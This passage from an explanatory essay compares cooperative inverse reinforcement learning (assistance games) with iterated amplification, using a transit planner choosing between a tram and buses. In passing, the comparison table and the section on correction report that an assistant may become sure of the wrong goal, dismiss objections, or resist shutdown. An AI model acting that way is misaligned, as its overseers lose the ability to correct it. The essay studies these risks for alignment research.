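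The third advantage is that the robot can help while it is still learning. When it sees Alice collecting ingredients, it can fetch the mixing bowl. Likewise, after the planner adds a detour to one route, the assistant can propose similar detours on others instead of waiting for the next project.

If all communication happens before any action, the two approaches are equivalent. Shah also points out that the argument is about ideal agents and doesn't explain how to build them. An assistant that is good at asking questions, such as the ones in the chat experiments, still needs a reasonable idea of the possible answers.

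### Dividing the comparison into questions

With amplification, the planner splits the question "Which of these two designs is better?" into parts for copies of the model, X. Christiano and colleagues suggest a long list of subquestions, including these:

- How useful is each design?
  - Which routes and groups of passengers does it serve well or badly?
  - How many people will use it, and will there be enough room for them?
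  - How often will it be late or out of service?
- How much does each design cost?
  - What did similar projects cost, and how is this one different?
  - What will maintenance cost?
  - How much will construction disrupt the city?
  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- What could go wrong with each design?

X would start with small questions, such as what a similar tram line cost to build, and work up to comparing whole designs. The list of subquestions doesn't have to be complete, because their answers only need to improve the verdict a little.

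If the copies do their work well, they produce the figures in the first table, but the planner still has to decide whether bringing 40,000 more people within reach of a stop is worth giving up $15 million a year in other benefits. In the assistance game, θ determines the answer, whereas in amplification the planner makes the judgement while combining the subanswers, and X learns from the result. Christiano and colleagues explain that with an outside measure of quality, nobody would need to propose subquestions, because an AI system could search for whatever best predicted that measure.

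Some value judgements are made further down the tree. To weigh present costs against later ones, someone has to look up interest rates, which are facts, and decide how much the city should care about the future. Suppose the tram will need a $100 million overhaul in 20 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, this counts as $82 million today, and at 5% it counts as $38 million. The planner may see only the total for maintenance and never learn that a copy of X chose the discount rate.

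The planner also has to know how the subanswers are related. Suppose the reports on passenger numbers, fare income and road traffic all favour the tram, and each one by itself would multiply the odds that the tram is better by four. If the odds start even, three independent reports would raise the probability to 98%. But if all three rely on the same forecast of population growth, they may amount to a single piece of evidence, which would raise it only to 80%. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing methods that break up tasks this way have no good solution to this problem.

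The finished model answers "build the bus network" in one pass, perhaps with reasons. Its answer reflects the priorities of the people who trained it. If they valued each person reached at $200, it would recommend the tram, even to a city that would pay $600 per person. The city could state its priorities in the question, or the model could learn to ask about them, if the amplified human does so when a question doesn't state them.

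### The two approaches side by side

This table brings together the differences:

| | CIRL | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Problem it addresses | The planner can't write down everything they want | The planner can't judge a whole transit system alone |
| Where the goal is represented | In θ, about which the assistant has a belief | In how people split questions and combine answers |
| The human's part | Makes choices, corrects drafts and answers questions while the assistant works | Splits questions and combines answers during training |
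| What the machine learns | What this planner wants | What an amplified human would answer |
| Most important assumption | The human model correctly links preferences to choices | Good judgement survives both splitting and distillation |
| Why it would accept correction | An objection is evidence that its plan is bad | Its overseers have trained it to |
| Typical failure | It becomes sure of the wrong θ and dismisses objections | Errors in the parts lead to a wrong answer that nobody can trace |
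| Largest test so far | Building houses in Minecraft, with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and 16 human participants | Five puzzles for the full method; whole novels for a version without the final distillation |

Where the goal is represented affects what people can check. The planner could look at the assistant's belief, see that it gives a 73% probability to $600, and correct it. Nobody knows how to read such a number from X. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, adds that an explicit reward function may also work better in new situations, such as another city. But when a system optimises a learned reward, a small error in that reward can lead to catastrophic failure, and imitation avoids some of that risk.

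Both reasons for accepting correction can fail. Russell's report acknowledges that a robot with a misspecified prior may still resist shutdown. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* points out that Christiano's approach depends on people having an idea of what it means to be helpful and keep the user in control, and on amplification preserving that idea. Amplification may not preserve it when someone deep in the tree is comparing maintenance costs and has no reason to think about who is in control.

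### Why the planner added the detour

Christiano and colleagues present amplification as an alternative to inferring the planner's preferences, partly because inference would require a model of human thought that nobody could check.

The assistant assumed that the planner knew how much delay the detour would cause. But a different planner might value reaching a person at $200, notice only a third of any delay, and choose more consistently, with a β of 15 instead of 5. To this planner, the detour seems to gain $200,000 and lose about $133,000. The apparent benefit of $67,000 is a third of what it was for the $600 planner, but β is three times as high, so the probability of adding the detour is again 73%. The two planners' probabilities also match for every other choice between reaching people and avoiding delays. The assistant could therefore watch either planner draw routes for years without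 being able to tell which one it was watching, even though one should get the buses and the other the tram.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano argues that even unlimited data wouldn't solve this. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The "easy" problem is to work out from that table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he thinks it remains wide open. A perfect prediction of the planner's behaviour would let the system draw routes as the planner does, mistakes included. To draw better ones, it needs a model of which parts of the planner's behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

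Ordinary machine learning doesn't help choose between the two descriptions of the planner, because it favours whichever model predicts best and they predict equally well. Christiano expects that describing how people depart from their goals will be about as hard as describing human behaviour completely. He doubts that the question of what a perfectly rational version of someone would do always has a good answer. A simple model of mistakes can be good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but he thinks the approach probably can't work for designing a city. He still considers it a particularly promising line of research, partly because people can build and test such systems now.

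In an assistance game, the robot can do more than watch. It could tell the planner that the detour costs $400,000 a year and see whether they keep it. A planner who had noticed only a third of the delay would probably remove the detour. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a similar assistant that estimates the user's mental limits, decides when to step in, and then either suggests an action or reminds the user of something they saw earlier.

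The assistant could also ask the planner for a number. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that people can communicate far more about their goals this way than by demonstrating them, but that it is more brittle. There is some limit on how badly a robot can misunderstand people if it assumes only that they do roughly what they want, but no limit if they use a code and the robot misreads it. For instance, the planner might rank five priorities from 1, the most important, to 5, while the assistant takes 5 to be the most important. It would then work hardest for what the planner cares about least. Questions and reminders can settle many doubts about the detour, but the assistant still needs a correct model of how the planner responds to them.

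### Whether amplification avoids the problem

With amplification, the planner asks copies of X how many people the detour would reach and how much the delay would cost. If the copies correctly answer 1,000 and $400,000, the planner can decide whether reaching each person is worth $400. Their answers correct a planner who would have underestimated the delay, and the system never has to work out whether an earlier choice was a preference or a mistake. Developers can also check X against its target by comparing its answers with the amplified human's, whereas they can't compare an estimate of θ with the planner's true θ.

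This gives amplification an advantage, but only if the judgements people make under these conditions are the right ones to learn from. Carroll says amplification assumes that people's considered judgement is as close as anyone can get to a true standard of aligned behaviour. He thinks this requires less of people than CIRL does. An assistance game needs a model of everything the human does, while designers of amplification can create a setting in which people think carefully.

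Both proposals still require someone to decide what counts as thinking carefully. A planner might refuse to spend $400 a year to bring one person within reach of a stop, but agree to spend $1.10 a day, which is about the same amount. In an assistance game, the human model has to specify how each answer relates to what the planner values. In amplification, X learns from whichever answer the subquestion's wording produced. A careful planner could ask the question both ways and think about why the answers differ, but the training doesn't require this.

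Splitting the task also helps more when people lack knowledge than when they all share a bias. If everyone who trains X thinks mainly about commuters and forgets parents taking children to school, further subquestions may repeat the omission. An assistance game could in principle correct this, but only if its human model included the bias. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that asking more often reduces only random errors.

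Irving, one of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate, suggests thinking of amplification and debate as faster ways to carry out an enormous computation that would follow every branch of the tree. Either method is safe only if that computation would be safe even with some errors, and if training produces a model that approximates it. Systematic human bias can make that computation unsafe, and then even perfect distillation wouldn't help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people oversee models more capable than themselves.

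Amplification therefore removes the need to separate preferences from mistakes in someone's past behaviour, but designers must still decide which of the person's judgements to trust. In an assistance game, they decide this when they write the human model. In amplification, they decide it through the instructions, the wording of questions and the choice of who answers them, where the decision may be harder to notice.

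### Amplification as an assistance game

Carroll argues that CIRL can describe most of the main approaches to alignment, including amplification. He describes amplification as a game with many teaching phases, followed by a phase in which the robot answers questions. In each teaching phase, the human shows the robot how to split and combine questions at the current level of difficulty, and the robot learns to imitate the result. RLHF also fits, as a game in which the robot repeatedly asks the human to compare two examples of behaviour. Russell's report similarly claims that many of the settings other safety groups study are assistance games in this broad sense.

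This makes it easier to compare what the methods assume. In every case, a human has information about the goal that the machine needs, but the methods can differ in how the machine interprets what the human does. X copies the amplified human's answers without considering why the human gave them. As in the office-supplies game, a robot can sometimes do better by considering the human's reasons, so amplification may not be the best strategy in the game that Carroll describes.

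But the description leaves out the reason for using amplification. In a CIRL game, the human knows θ and can plan perfectly, so a transit planner in that role would already know whether the tram or the buses were better and could say so. Real planners may know fairly well what they care about and still be unable to work out which design serves it best. The subquestions are meant to solve this difficulty, but the basic game can't represent it because it ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. Carroll acknowledges that standard decision theory has no good way to account for people's limited reasoning, and considers CIRL's assumptions about the human particularly strong.

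The description also doesn't show how to train a model to fill its role in the game. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. They can identify what a safe interaction with an advanced system would look like, but they don't show how to build the system. He didn't expect that designing current systems as solutions to assistance games would meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals weren't good enough.

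### Using both

Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from what the trained system does. For example, learning from human feedback could produce an assistant that asks questions and keeps learning, or one that fixes its idea of the goal before it acts. Iterated amplification is mainly a way to train a model, while an assistance game mainly describes how an assistant should behave, so developers could use both.

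One option is for an amplified human to supply the evidence from which the assistant learns:

1. The assistant works out that the value of reaching one more person could change which design it should choose.
2. It asks the planner whether to keep the detour.
3. The planner asks copies of X about the delay and the people the detour would serve, and then decides.
4. The assistant updates its belief about θ, giving this decision more weight than a quick, unaided one.

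If the copies' help raised the planner's β from 5 to 15, one decision to keep the detour would increase the probability of the $600 value from 50% to 95%, rather than to 73%, as it would with β at 5. The copies would also have told the planner about the full delay, so the assistant would no longer have to guess how much of it the planner had noticed.

The assistant could treat the copies' mistakes as evidence of what the planner wants. Suppose they wrongly estimate that the delay costs $100,000. A planner who values reaching a person at $200 will then think the detour is worth $100,000 overall, and will keep it 82% of the time. If the assistant assumes that the planner had the right figure, it will again become 95% sure that the planner values reaching a person at $600. It will recommend the buses, although the tram is worth $7 million a year more to this planner. Better help makes the assistant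 more confident, so the accuracy of that help matters more.

The proposals can also be combined the other way round, with preference inference used to answer subquestions in the amplification tree. Christiano suggests that IRL in simple domains might serve as a building block for a larger solution, and Carroll notes that amplification could use it. One subquestion might be how much longer passengers will wait to avoid a walk. Travel records contain many such choices, and a simple model of passengers' mistakes may be good enough to interpret them. The planner would then decide how much weight to give the passengers' preferences.

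A third option is to train X to answer "What should the assistant do next?" instead of "Which design is better?" An amplified human who saw that the choice depended on the outlying districts might answer that the assistant should ask the planner about them. X would learn to ask without having to calculate a probability for every possible θ. But nobody could read its beliefs directly, and it might fail to ask in situations the training didn't cover.

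Developers have built parts of such a combination. The model that summarised novels, for instance, learned from people's judgements of small parts of the task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term *amplified oversight* for methods that help people give feedback on systems more capable than themselves. An AI system might point to the few lines of a long contract that contain a possible flaw, so that a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real.

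*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the results of such methods as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a model that looks for errors in another model's work, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. For the combination to work, the planner has to contribute something the copies of X lack, such as knowledge of what the planner values.

There appears to be no published system in which an amplified human supplies the evidence for an assistant that remains uncertain about θ and decides when to ask. The Minecraft assistant learned from people without such help, and amplified oversight usually produces training ratings rather than a belief that the assistant keeps updating. A small test seems feasible. Researchers could tell each participant how much reaching one more person is worth, then ask them to choose between transit plans too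 complicated to compare unaided. Because the researchers would know the true value, they could measure whether an assistant infers it more accurately when participants have help, and how quickly any advantage disappears when the help contains mistakes.
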